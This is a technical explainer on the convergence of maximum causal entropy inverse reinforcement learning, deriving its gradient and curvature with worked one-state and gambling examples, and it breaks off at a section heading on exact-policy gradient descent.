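# Convergence of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and of iterative teaching

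## What does the method infer from demonstrations, and what can "converge" mean?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of that reward as possible. Often nobody can write the function down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers but did not believe they could state the weights on these factors, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

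Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE-IRL) adjusts the weights in a reward function until the behaviour those weights predict agrees, on average, with the demonstrations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of the IRL problem. Iterative teaching adds a teacher who already knows the right weights and picks the demonstrations one at a time so that the learner reaches those weights sooner. In both settings the theory is mostly about convergence, meaning whether the learner's estimate settles, where it settles, and how much work that takes.

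### States, policies and feature counts

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken there:

(S, A, P, P₀, γ, r)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and P₀ the distribution of starting states. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The reward function r(s, a) gives the payoff of each action in each state. In the basic form of IRL, the learner knows all of these except r.

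A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions that the demonstrator's policy produces:

ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Features are the measurable aspects of a situation that might matter to the demonstrator, collected in a vector φ(s, a). In the driving example one feature could be 1 when the car has just hit another and 0 otherwise. The feature expectation of a policy is the discounted sum of features it collects on average, and the occupancy measure is enough to compute it:

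μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ ρ(s, a) φ(s, a), with the last sum over all state-action pairs

For a single demonstration ξ, μ(ξ) is the feature sum collected along it. Most of the theory assumes a reward linear in the features, r(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a), where λ is the vector of reward weights. The value of a policy, meaning its expected discounted reward, is then λ · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever λ is.

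### From many possible rewards to one policy

The idea of inferring objectives from behaviour predates the name "inverse reinforcement learning". Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace it to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control and a 1998 paper by Russell. The inference is difficult because the same behaviour can fit many reward functions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration.

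Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition for a policy that takes action a₁ everywhere, which is that the expected value of the next state after a₁ must be at least as high as after any other action. For a fixed policy, value is linear in reward, so these conditions are linear inequalities on the reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, and multiplying any solution by a hundred gives another solution. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions with a heuristic, using linear programming to find the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still list this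 ambiguity first among the reasons why the problem is difficult.

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by not trying to identify the true reward. If a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's, then by the linearity just described, its value under the true reward is also within ε of the demonstrator's, provided the true weights have length at most one. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. They state that the procedure need not recover the true reward.

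Feature matching leaves an ambiguity of its own, because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, broke the tie with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions that fit the constraints, choose the most uncertain one, since any other expresses a preference that the data do not support. Over paths in a world without chance, the result is

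P(ξ) ∝ exp(λ · μ(ξ))

so equally rewarding paths are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more so. They tested the model on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with a road network of over 300,000 segments and 22 counts describing each route. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance of the routes drivers actually took, against 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for simply predicting the fastest route. The gains are modest, but the road network did suit the method in one important respect: a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road. Nothing in that MDP was random.

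### Why the entropy has to be causal

With random transitions, the entropy of a whole trajectory mixes two kinds of uncertainty, the demonstrator's and the world's. Suppose a state offers two actions with equal reward. One leads to a single certain outcome. The other is a lottery ticket with nine equally likely outcomes, and the demonstrations contain nothing that bears on the choice. An uncommitted modeller should give each action probability one half. But if p is the probability of buying the ticket, the entropy of the trajectory is

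−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + p ln 9

which is largest where p/(1 − p) = 9, or p = 0.9. The model predicts gambling nine times out of ten, purely because gambles have many outcomes.

Conditioning on the states does not repair this. The entropy of the actions given the complete sequence of states, later ones included, is zero here for every p, because anyone who sees the outcome knows which action produced it. Maximising that quantity selects nothing. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, located the error in the conditioning: future states cannot influence earlier actions, so a model of those actions must not use them. The causal entropy conditions each action only on what the agent knew at the time. In an MDP that reduces to the current state:

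H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

In the lottery, the last term, p ln 9, disappears and the maximum is at p = 0.5. Gleave and Toyer's version of the definition discounts the entropy in the same way as the reward.

The 2008 method had a related weakness. For random environments, it used an approximation that multiplies exp(λ · μ(ξ)) by the transition probabilities along the path, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a sure two-step route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the sure route gets weight e, the lucky shortcut gets e/2, and the unlucky shortcut gets almost none. The approximation therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost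 never lands in the bad state. In effect, it lets the agent choose the lucky outcome for a reward penalty of log 2. The causal model instead uses the shortcut's expected reward, −49.5, and gives it a probability of about 10⁻²².

### The problem and its solution

MCE-IRL can now be stated in one line:

maximise H(π) over policies π, subject to μ(π) = μ(demonstrator)

The reward weights do not appear in it. They enter as Lagrange multipliers, one per feature, each of them a price on missing the corresponding feature count. For given prices, the policy that maximises entropy plus priced features satisfies three equations:

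Q(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This is the soft Bellman policy. Q is the value of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards, and V is the value of being in state s. Replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum over actions turns the first two equations into the ordinary Bellman equations for an optimal policy. The log-sum-exp is a softened maximum. When one action is far better than the rest, it nearly equals that action's Q, and when two actions tie, it exceeds their common Q by ln 2, the entropy of a fair coin toss. λ appears where a reward would in these equations, so it makes sense to read it as a reward. Its scale also matters, because doubling λ makes a soft policy pick the better action more reliably, whereas it leaves an optimal policy unchanged.

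With a finite horizon, one pass backwards from the last step solves the equations. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, repeating the updates for Q and V (soft value iteration) converges to the unique solution from any starting point, because each update brings any two candidate solutions closer together (it is a contraction).

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey require feature counts that some policy can achieve, and they assume a solution that gives every action positive probability. They also call the problem convex, whereas Gleave and Toyer say it is not convex in general. The two papers use different variables. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey use the probability of a whole action sequence given the states as they unfold, and feature expectations are linear in that probability. Gleave and Toyer use the separate action probabilities at each step, which multiply together.

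The 2010 paper gives a reason to prefer the most uncertain policy. If an adversary may choose any demonstrator with the observed feature expectations, the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes the worst-case prediction loss, where the loss for each action taken is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave it. This does not guarantee that the recovered weights are the demonstrator's own. The method can also learn from imperfect demonstrations. From five deliberately noisy flights of a simulated helicopter, each 100 steps long, it learned a cost function whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations. A maximum-margin method did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. Ziebart's (2010) thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, develops the principle at length, for games as well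 as for control.

Economists had already arrived at the same choice model in a different way. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each engine. From ten years of records on 104 buses, Rust inferred the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal, which he described in a footnote as solving the "inverse" problem. Like MCE-IRL, his algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop solves the whole decision problem numerically for a trial set of costs, and the outer loop scores the result against the records and adjusts the costs.

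The link to entropy comes from assuming that each option carries a random shock, which Zurcher knows and the researcher cannot see, and that Zurcher then picks the best option without error. For standard logit shocks, the expected value of the best option is a constant plus log Σ exp of the options' values, as the textbook chapter *Dynamic Discrete Choice* shows. The constant cancels out of the choice probabilities. Accordingly, the bus problem in econirl's software documentation page *Bus engine replacement* has a log-sum-exp value and an exponential policy, the same equations as above. The interpretations differ, since the economist's agent never errs and the IRL demonstrator may, but a convergence proof uses only the equations.

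### The smallest example

Take an MDP with one state and two actions, where each demonstration is a single choice. The first action has feature 1 and the second has feature 0, so there is one weight, λ. Then Q is λ for the first action and 0 for the second, V = log(1 + exp(λ)), and the first action has probability

σ(λ) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ))

The probability of the first action, σ(λ), is also the feature expectation. Suppose the demonstrator takes the first action 80% of the time. Matching features then requires σ(λ) = 0.8, so the target weight is λ* = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

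Someone who cared only about reward would take the first action every time and earn 1.386. The demonstrator earns an average of 0.8 × 1.386 = 1.109, and the choice has an entropy of 0.500. The sum of the two, 1.609, equals V at λ*. No other policy has a higher total, so in this model, which counts entropy as well as reward, the demonstrator is behaving optimally even though it takes the lower-reward action 20% of the time.

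### What may converge

An IRL algorithm starts from some λ and changes it step by step. A theorem that says the algorithm converges could refer to the loss (the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrated actions), to the gradient of that loss, or to the feature expectations. It could equally refer to the policy, to the value that the policy earns under the true reward, or to the reward weights themselves. In MCE-IRL the gradient is the gap in feature expectations, so those two go together. The others can move at very different speeds, even in the one-weight example:

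| λ | Distance to λ* | Probability of first action | Feature gap | Loss above its minimum | Value shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.1927 | 0.416 |
| 1 | 0.386 | 0.731 | 0.069 | 0.0129 | 0.096 |
| 1.3 | 0.086 | 0.786 | 0.014 | 0.0006 | 0.020 |
| 1.386 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error in the weight shrinks about 16-fold between the first row and the third, and the excess loss shrinks about 300-fold. Near the minimum, the excess loss is roughly proportional to the square of the weight error, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that the weights have converged. The loss can't fall below 0.500 here, which is the demonstrator's own unpredictability.

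If the weights converge to λ*, everything else in the table follows. The converse is false, as two small changes to the example show. In the first, the demonstrator always takes the first action. The loss then keeps falling as λ grows and has no minimum at any finite weight. At λ = 10 the policy takes that action 99.995% of the time, and λ is still rising. The assumption that every action has positive probability rules this case out. In the second, both actions have an extra feature that always equals 1. This feature adds the same amount to both Q values and cancels from the policy, so its weight stays at its initial value while the loss, the gradient and the policy all converge.

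"Converge" can also refer to different limits. Suppose the learner has seen ten choices, and seven of them were the first action, a result this demonstrator produces one time in five. Gradient descent on those ten choices converges to ln(7/3) = 0.847. More steps bring the learner closer to 0.847, but reaching the demonstrator's true value of 1.386 requires more demonstrations.

### What may be counted, and how fast is fast

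A claim about convergence speed needs a unit, which can be iterations, environment samples or demonstrations. An iteration is one update of λ, and it may require a lot of computation because the basic algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations again each time. Environment samples are the transitions a learner must try out when it does not know the transition probabilities or cannot solve the equations exactly. Demonstrations are usually the scarcest of the three because a person has to produce them.

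Abbeel and Ng bounded two of these counts, iterations and demonstrations, in separate theorems. With k features and the demonstrator's feature expectations known exactly, their algorithm stops after a number of iterations of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²), times a logarithm. When the learner has to estimate those expectations, 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. In experiments on a 128-by-128 grid, they plotted the distance to the demonstrator over 30 iterations and, separately, performance as the number of demonstrations rose from one to 100,000. A sequential learner, the usual kind in iterative teaching, takes one gradient step after each demonstration, so the number of iterations equals the number of demonstrations.

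Rates describe how the error falls as the count grows. Convergence is linear when each step multiplies the error by a constant factor below one, so that an accuracy of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps. (The name comes from the straight line that the error makes on a logarithmic scale.) It is sublinear when the error falls only like a power of the number of steps k, such as 1/k or 1/√k. Starting from an error of 1, the steps needed are:

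| Error after k steps | To reach 0.1 | To reach 0.01 | To reach 0.001 | To reach 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ᵏ (linear) | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9ᵏ (linear) | 22 | 44 | 66 | 132 |
| 0.999ᵏ (linear) | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 1/k (sublinear) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/√k (sublinear) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |

Linear convergence is eventually faster than 1/k, but it may take many iterations to get ahead. With a factor of 0.999, it needs more iterations than 1/k at every accuracy in the table except the last, so a theorem that proves a linear rate without bounding the factor guarantees little in practice. In soft value iteration, the discount factor γ provides the bound. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so reducing the error a millionfold takes up to 132 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 1,375 at γ = 0.99.

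The rate also depends on which quantity a theorem tracks. When the excess loss behaves like the square of the weight error, as it does near λ* in the example, and the excess loss falls like 1/k, the weight error falls only like 1/√k. By the table, reaching an error of 0.001 takes a thousand steps at the 1/k rate and a million at the 1/√k rate.

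## Why is the gradient a difference of feature counts?

MCE-IRL finds the reward weights by gradient descent, so its speed depends on the slope and the curvature of its loss. When the reward is linear in the features, the slope is the learner's feature expectations minus the demonstrator's:

∇L(λ) = μ(π_λ) − μ_E

Here π_λ is the soft Bellman policy for the weights λ, and μ_E denotes the demonstrator's feature expectations. Changing a single weight changes Q and V in many states, and therefore the action probabilities, but none of those changes appears on the right-hand side of the formula.

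Two derivations lead to the formula, one starting from the constrained entropy problem and the other from the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations. They agree on average, but with a finite number of demonstrations from a random environment they can lead to quite different weights.

### The dual problem

The Lagrangian of the constrained entropy problem is

Λ(π, λ) = H(π) + λ · (μ(π) − μ_E)

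For fixed λ, the policy that maximises this expression is π_λ. The maximum of the part that depends on the policy, H(π) + λ · μ(π), is the expected soft value of the start state. In a single state, as in the one-state example of the previous section, V is the highest total of expected reward and entropy that any policy can reach. With more steps, Q already contains the best total obtainable from the next state onwards, so the same fact applies again at each state. Subtracting the demonstrator's reward gives the dual function, which is the loss that MCE-IRL minimises:

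L(λ) = E[V(s₀)] − λ · μ_E

The learner maximises entropy by minimising L(λ), which is an upper bound on the entropy of every policy that matches the demonstrator's features. The bound holds because a matching policy incurs no penalty, whatever the value of λ. If the gradient is zero at some λ*, then π_λ* matches the features and its entropy equals L(λ*), so no matching policy can have higher entropy.

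That argument does not require the original problem to be convex, so Gleave and Toyer can apply the standard method for convex problems to their non-convex version. The method works as long as the gradient is zero at some finite λ*.

The dual also explains why the changes in the action probabilities drop out. L(λ) is the maximum of Λ over policies. A small change in λ shifts the best policy slightly, but this shift has no first-order effect on Λ because the best policy maximizes Λ. The gradient of L is therefore the gradient of Λ with the policy held fixed at π_λ, and since Λ is then linear in λ, this gradient is its slope, μ(π_λ) − μ_E.

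### Differentiating the soft value

A direct calculation gives the same result, and its intermediate steps are also needed for the curvature. Differentiating V = log Σ exp Q with respect to the weights gives

∇V(s) = Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) ∇Q(s, a) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) = Σₐ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)

because exp Q divided by the sum of exp Q is exactly the soft Bellman policy. Differentiating Q = λ · φ + γE[V] gives

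∇Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[∇V(s′) | s, a]

Together these are the ordinary Bellman equations for evaluating a fixed policy, with the feature vector in place of the reward. Substituting one into the other T times unrolls the recursion:

∇V(s₀) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] + γᵀ E[∇V(sₜ)], with t = T in the subscripts

With bounded features and γ below 1, the last term vanishes as T grows. With a finite horizon, it is zero once T reaches the end. The remaining terms are the learner's expected discounted sum of features from s₀, and averaging over start states gives μ(π_λ). The demonstrator's part of the loss, −λ · μ_E, contributes −μ_E to the gradient.

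*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the result with a finite horizon for general state and action spaces, not only finite ones. Although the soft value includes an entropy bonus, its derivative when the reward changes in any direction h is just the ordinary value of h under the current policy.

A small problem with a random transition illustrates the recursion. The learner may stop, which yields nothing, or gamble. Gambling leads with equal probability to a winning state, whose only action has feature 1, or a losing state, whose only action has feature 0. Rewards are undiscounted, and a single weight λ multiplies the feature. The recursion begins at the final states, where V is λ for winning and 0 for losing, so Q is λ/2 for gambling and 0 for stopping. The learner therefore gambles with probability σ(λ/2). The gradient ∇V is 1 in the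 winning state and 0 in the losing state, so ∇Q is 1/2 for gambling, and ∇V at the start is σ(λ/2)/2. This is the probability of gambling times the probability of then winning, which equals the expected feature count.

To compute the gradient, a learner first solves the soft Bellman equations for the current λ, then rolls the resulting policy forward to find how often it visits each state-action pair. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) instead works with ∇Q, which it calls the "soft Q-gradient", and notes that ∇Q solves a system of linear equations. That system contains the policy's action probabilities, so the learner still has to solve for Q first.

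The update is then

λ ← λ − η(μ(π_λ) − μ_E)

with step size η. If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the learner does, the weight on that feature goes up. In the one-state example, the gradient at λ = 0 is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. A step of size 1 moves λ to 0.3, where the learner takes the first action 57.4% of the time and the gradient has shrunk to −0.226.

### The same gradient from the likelihood

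The second derivation forgets about constraints and asks which weights make the demonstrated actions most probable. The loss is the expected negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, discounted like the reward:

c(λ) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π_λ(aₜ | sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))]

The states and actions inside the expectation come from the demonstrator, while V and Q come from the learner's model. Written out in order, the sum is

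V(s₀) − Q(s₀, a₀) + γV(s₁) − γQ(s₁, a₁) + γ²V(s₂) − …

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pair each Q with the V that follows it. By definition, Q(s₀, a₀) is λ · φ(s₀, a₀) plus γ times the expected V of the next state. The demonstrator acts in the same environment that the learner models, so the average of V(s₁) over demonstrations is that same expectation. The two V terms cancel, and the pair −Q(s₀, a₀) + γV(s₁) leaves only −λ · φ(s₀, a₀). Every later pair likewise leaves one step of reward. Only the first term, V(s₀), has no partner. The total is

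c(λ) = E[V(s₀)] − λ · μ_E

which is the dual loss again, so the gradient is also the same. Kamalaruban and colleagues carry out the cancellation on the gradients of the terms rather than on the terms themselves, which lets them treat nonlinear rewards in the same proof.

The cancellation requires the demonstrator and the learner's model to share transition probabilities, but the demonstrator need not follow a soft Bellman policy. In the teaching problem of Kamalaruban and colleagues, for instance, the teacher follows an ordinary optimal policy, and the gradient formula still holds.

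The word "likelihood" is slightly loose when γ is below 1. Gleave and Toyer define a discounted likelihood, which raises the probability of the action at time t to the power γᵗ. This pushes the probabilities of later actions towards 1, so the products no longer sum to one over all trajectories. With γ = 1 it is the ordinary likelihood. Kamalaruban and colleagues also include a factor of 1 − γ in their definition of the occupancy measure, but their proof drops it. The factor changes only the scale of the gradient, so adjusting the step size compensates for it, by a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99.

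The likelihood view also gives the loss a meaning away from its minimum. In the undiscounted, finite-horizon setting of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the loss exceeds the demonstrator's own entropy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories to the learner's. This divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the two give to a demonstrated trajectory, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. In the one-state example at λ = 0, it is

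0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193

which is the excess loss listed for λ = 0 in the previous section.

### The curvature of the loss

The second derivative determines how fast gradient descent can go and how precisely a given number of demonstrations fixes the weights. It comes from differentiating ∇V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a) once more. The action probabilities change at the rate

∇π(a | s) = π(a | s)(∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s))

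Since ∇V(s) is the average of ∇Q(s, a) over actions, the part of the second derivative that comes from the changing probabilities is the covariance of ∇Q(s, a) when a is drawn from the policy. The other part is the average of ∇²Q. For a linear reward, φ does not depend on λ, so ∇²Q is just γ times the expected ∇²V of the next state:

∇²V(s) = Covₐ[∇Q(s, a)] + γ E[∇²V(s′)]

Unrolling this recursion like the earlier one gives

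∇²L(λ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Covₐ[∇Q(sₜ, a)]]

with states drawn from the learner's policy. The vector ∇Q(s, a) is the feature sum that the learner expects if it takes a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The curvature is therefore large when the learner often has to choose between actions with very different expected feature sums and is undecided between them. It is small when the learner's mind is nearly made up, or when every choice leads to about the same features.

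A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, and so is a discounted sum of covariance matrices. L is therefore convex for linear rewards, at every λ and for any demonstrator. A shorter proof is that Λ(π, λ) is linear in λ for each fixed policy, and the maximum of any collection of linear functions is convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this argument to show that the loss is convex in the reward function itself. They also show that, with no discounting, the second derivative is proportional to the Fisher information of the learner's trajectory distribution, the standard measure of how much a sample reveals about a parameter.

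The demonstrations do not appear in the formula for the curvature because they enter L only through the linear term −λ · μ_E. A poor demonstrator and a good one therefore produce losses with the same curvature at each λ, though the minima are in different places.

In the one-state example, ∇Q is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the curvature is σ(λ)(1 − σ(λ)):

| λ | Gradient | Curvature |
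|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1.386 (λ*) | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.19995 | 0.00005 |

The excess loss in the previous section behaved like the square of the weight error because the loss has a curvature of 0.16 at its minimum. Near λ*, the excess loss is about 0.16/2 = 0.08 times that square, so an error of 0.086 gives 0.0006, as in the earlier table. Dividing the gradient by the curvature can also give a better step. At λ = 0, this step is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, which covers most of the distance to λ*. But as the last row shows, the loss is almost a straight line far from λ*, and its curvature has no positive lower bound over all λ.

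### Flat directions

The curvature along a direction v is zero exactly when, in each state the learner can reach, v · ∇Q(s, a) is the same for every action. Moving λ along v then changes all the Q values in a state by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. The constant feature from the previous section gives one such direction.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the flat directions are the same at every λ, and that two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by a flat direction. This is because every soft Bellman policy gives every action positive probability, so all of them reach the same set of states, and a difference between two actions that matters under one policy matters under all. If several weight vectors minimise the expected loss, they also differ only by flat directions, which *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for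 Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) derives from the same second derivative.

When the demonstrator's feature expectations are exact, gradient descent never moves along a flat direction v. Every policy, including the demonstrator's, has the same expected total of v · φ, so the gradient, which is the difference between two policies' feature expectations, has no component along v.

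### When the curvature is a covariance of whole trajectories

Descriptions of maximum entropy IRL often give the second derivative as the covariance of the feature sum μ(ξ) over whole trajectories, which is correct when the transitions are deterministic, the start state is fixed and γ = 1. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(λ · μ(ξ)), as in the 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues, and the second derivative of the logarithm of the normalising constant is the covariance of μ(ξ).

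When transitions are random, the curvature no longer equals the covariance of the trajectory's feature sums, because chance also makes those sums vary. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the variance of a trajectory's total into a part due to the agent's choices and a part due to the environment. Only the first part enters the curvature. In the gambling problem at λ = 0, the learner gambles half the time, and the expected feature sum is 1/2 after gambling and 0 after stopping. The curvature is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/2)² = 0.0625. The feature sum over the whole trajectory is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.1875. The extra 0.125 comes from the coin, so using the trajectory covariance here would overestimate the curvature by a factor of three.

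Even in a deterministic environment, discounting makes the covariance of μ(ξ) over whole trajectories differ from the curvature. The choice made at time t contributes to μ(ξ) with a factor γᵗ, so it contributes to the covariance with a factor γ²ᵗ, but it contributes to the curvature with a factor γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a choice made ten steps in has 35% as much weight in the covariance as in the curvature.

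### Luck in a finite sample

The cancellation in the likelihood derivation replaced V at the demonstrator's actual next state with V's expected value. This is exact over infinitely many demonstrations. In a finite sample, the next states depend partly on chance, and Gleave and Toyer point out that the step is then only an approximation, though a reasonable one if the dataset is large enough.

The leftover has a simple form. For a single demonstration, the negative log-likelihood equals V(s₀) − λ · μ(ξ) plus

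Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ])

Each term is how much better or worse the next state was than expected. Feature matching leaves this sum, the demonstrator's luck, in μ(ξ), while the exact likelihood subtracts it. With deterministic transitions, every term is zero and the two methods coincide. A random start state adds another such term unless the learner computes its own feature expectations from the observed start state, as the sequential learner of Kamalaruban and colleagues does.

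How large the difference can be is clear from the gambling problem. Suppose that six of ten demonstrations are gambles. The likelihood depends only on the choices, so its best weight solves σ(λ/2) = 0.6, which gives λ = 0.81 however the gambles turned out. Feature matching requires σ(λ/2)/2 to equal the fraction of demonstrations that ended in a win:

| Wins in six gambles | Chance of this many | Weight from feature matching | Weight from likelihood |
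|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −2.77 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 23% | −0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 23% | 2.77 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 9% | no finite value | 0.81 |

With two wins, feature matching implies that the demonstrator dislikes winning. With five, the learner would have to win half of its trials, which requires gambling every time, and no finite weight produces that. With six, even a learner that always gambled would win too rarely to match the demonstrator.

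The effect is just as visible in single steps. At λ = 0 the learner expects a feature sum of 0.25. A demonstrated gamble that wins gives the gradient 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and one that loses gives 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. A decision to stop would also give 0.25, so the learner makes the same update after a lost gamble as after a refusal to gamble. The gradient of the likelihood is ∇V − ∇Q = 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 whether the gamble wins or loses. This equals the average of −0.75 and 0.25, so feature matching gives the right gradient on average here, but with more noise.

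Weights can diverge along flat directions, where changing them does not change the policy. For example, the gambling problem could have a second feature, equal to 1 in the winning state and −1 in the losing state. Its expected value after a gamble is zero, so its weight has no effect on behaviour. If four of six gambles happen to win, the feature averages 0.2 in the demonstrations, but its expected value is 0 under every policy the learner can adopt. The gradient stays at −0.2, so the weight grows without limit.

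The exact likelihood is not hard to compute. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) gives a backward recursion for the log-probability of each observed action and its gradient. But the negative log-likelihood of a finite sample need not be convex. Each −Q in it contains −γE[V(s′)], which is concave in λ because V is convex. The γV(sₜ₊₁) from the next step cancels this term in expectation, but it may not do so in a sample, because the demonstrator may have landed in a state whose V has less curvature than the average.

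Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case with two decisions in which the negative log-likelihood of a single demonstration is not convex in the reward weights. In the first state, action a always leads to state y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second decision, only action a carries a reward, with one weight for taking it in x and another for taking it in y. The demonstration takes b, lands in y, and takes a there. Its negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at the weights (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2). Halfway between them, at (−1, 3), it is 1.64, and a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

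They conclude that it is unclear whether maximum likelihood is computationally tractable with random transitions, whereas feature matching stays convex on every sample. The choice is therefore between feature matching, which wastes information, and maximum likelihood, which may trap a gradient method in a local optimum. A single demonstration is an extreme case, because the leftover terms average out as demonstrations accumulate. The problem is most serious for a sequential learner, which takes a full step after each demonstration. Kamalaruban and colleagues give their sequential learner the feature-matching step and describe it as an "empirical counterpart" of the expected gradient.

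### Rewards that are not linear in the weights

If the reward is some other function r_λ(s, a), such as a neural network with weights λ, both calculations go through with ∇r_λ in place of φ. The gradient is then

∇L(λ) = Σ (ρ_learner(s, a) − ρ_demonstrator(s, a)) ∇r_λ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and ρ is the occupancy measure. The reward should fall where the learner spends more time than the demonstrator and rise where it spends less, and ∇r_λ translates those wishes into changes of the weights. For a linear reward, ∇r_λ = φ, and the formula reduces to the difference of feature expectations.

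Convexity does not survive. The loss is still convex as a function of the reward, but the reward is now a curved function of λ, so the second derivative gains a term:

∇²L(λ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Covₐ[∇Q(sₜ, a)]] + Σ (ρ_learner(s, a) − ρ_demonstrator(s, a)) ∇²r_λ(s, a)

The new term can be positive or negative, so the loss can curve downwards at some points. The loss still cannot curve downwards at a perfect fit, where the occupancy measures agree and the term is zero.

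Suppose the reward for the first action in the one-state example is λ² instead of λ. The gradient is then 2λ(σ(λ²) − 0.8). At λ = 0 it is zero even though the learner takes the first action 50% of the time rather than 80%. The second derivative there is 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6, so λ = 0 is a local maximum of the loss, and a learner that starts there never moves. The minima are at λ = 1.177 and λ = −1.177, which give the same reward. Kamalaruban and colleagues also use a reward with a squared term in one of their driving experiments, where they add the square of one weighted feature sum to another weighted feature sum.

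Nonlinear rewards also weaken the justification for the method. The weights are no longer Lagrange multipliers on feature-matching constraints, and Gleave and Toyer say that the feature-matching argument is lost, although the approach appears to work well in practice. Kamalaruban and colleagues add that the learner's policy is not always the solution to an entropy problem. The likelihood is still well defined for any reward function. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) writes the likelihood in terms of the soft Q and V and differentiates it for a general parametric reward.

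## How fast does gradient descent converge when each policy is computed exactly?

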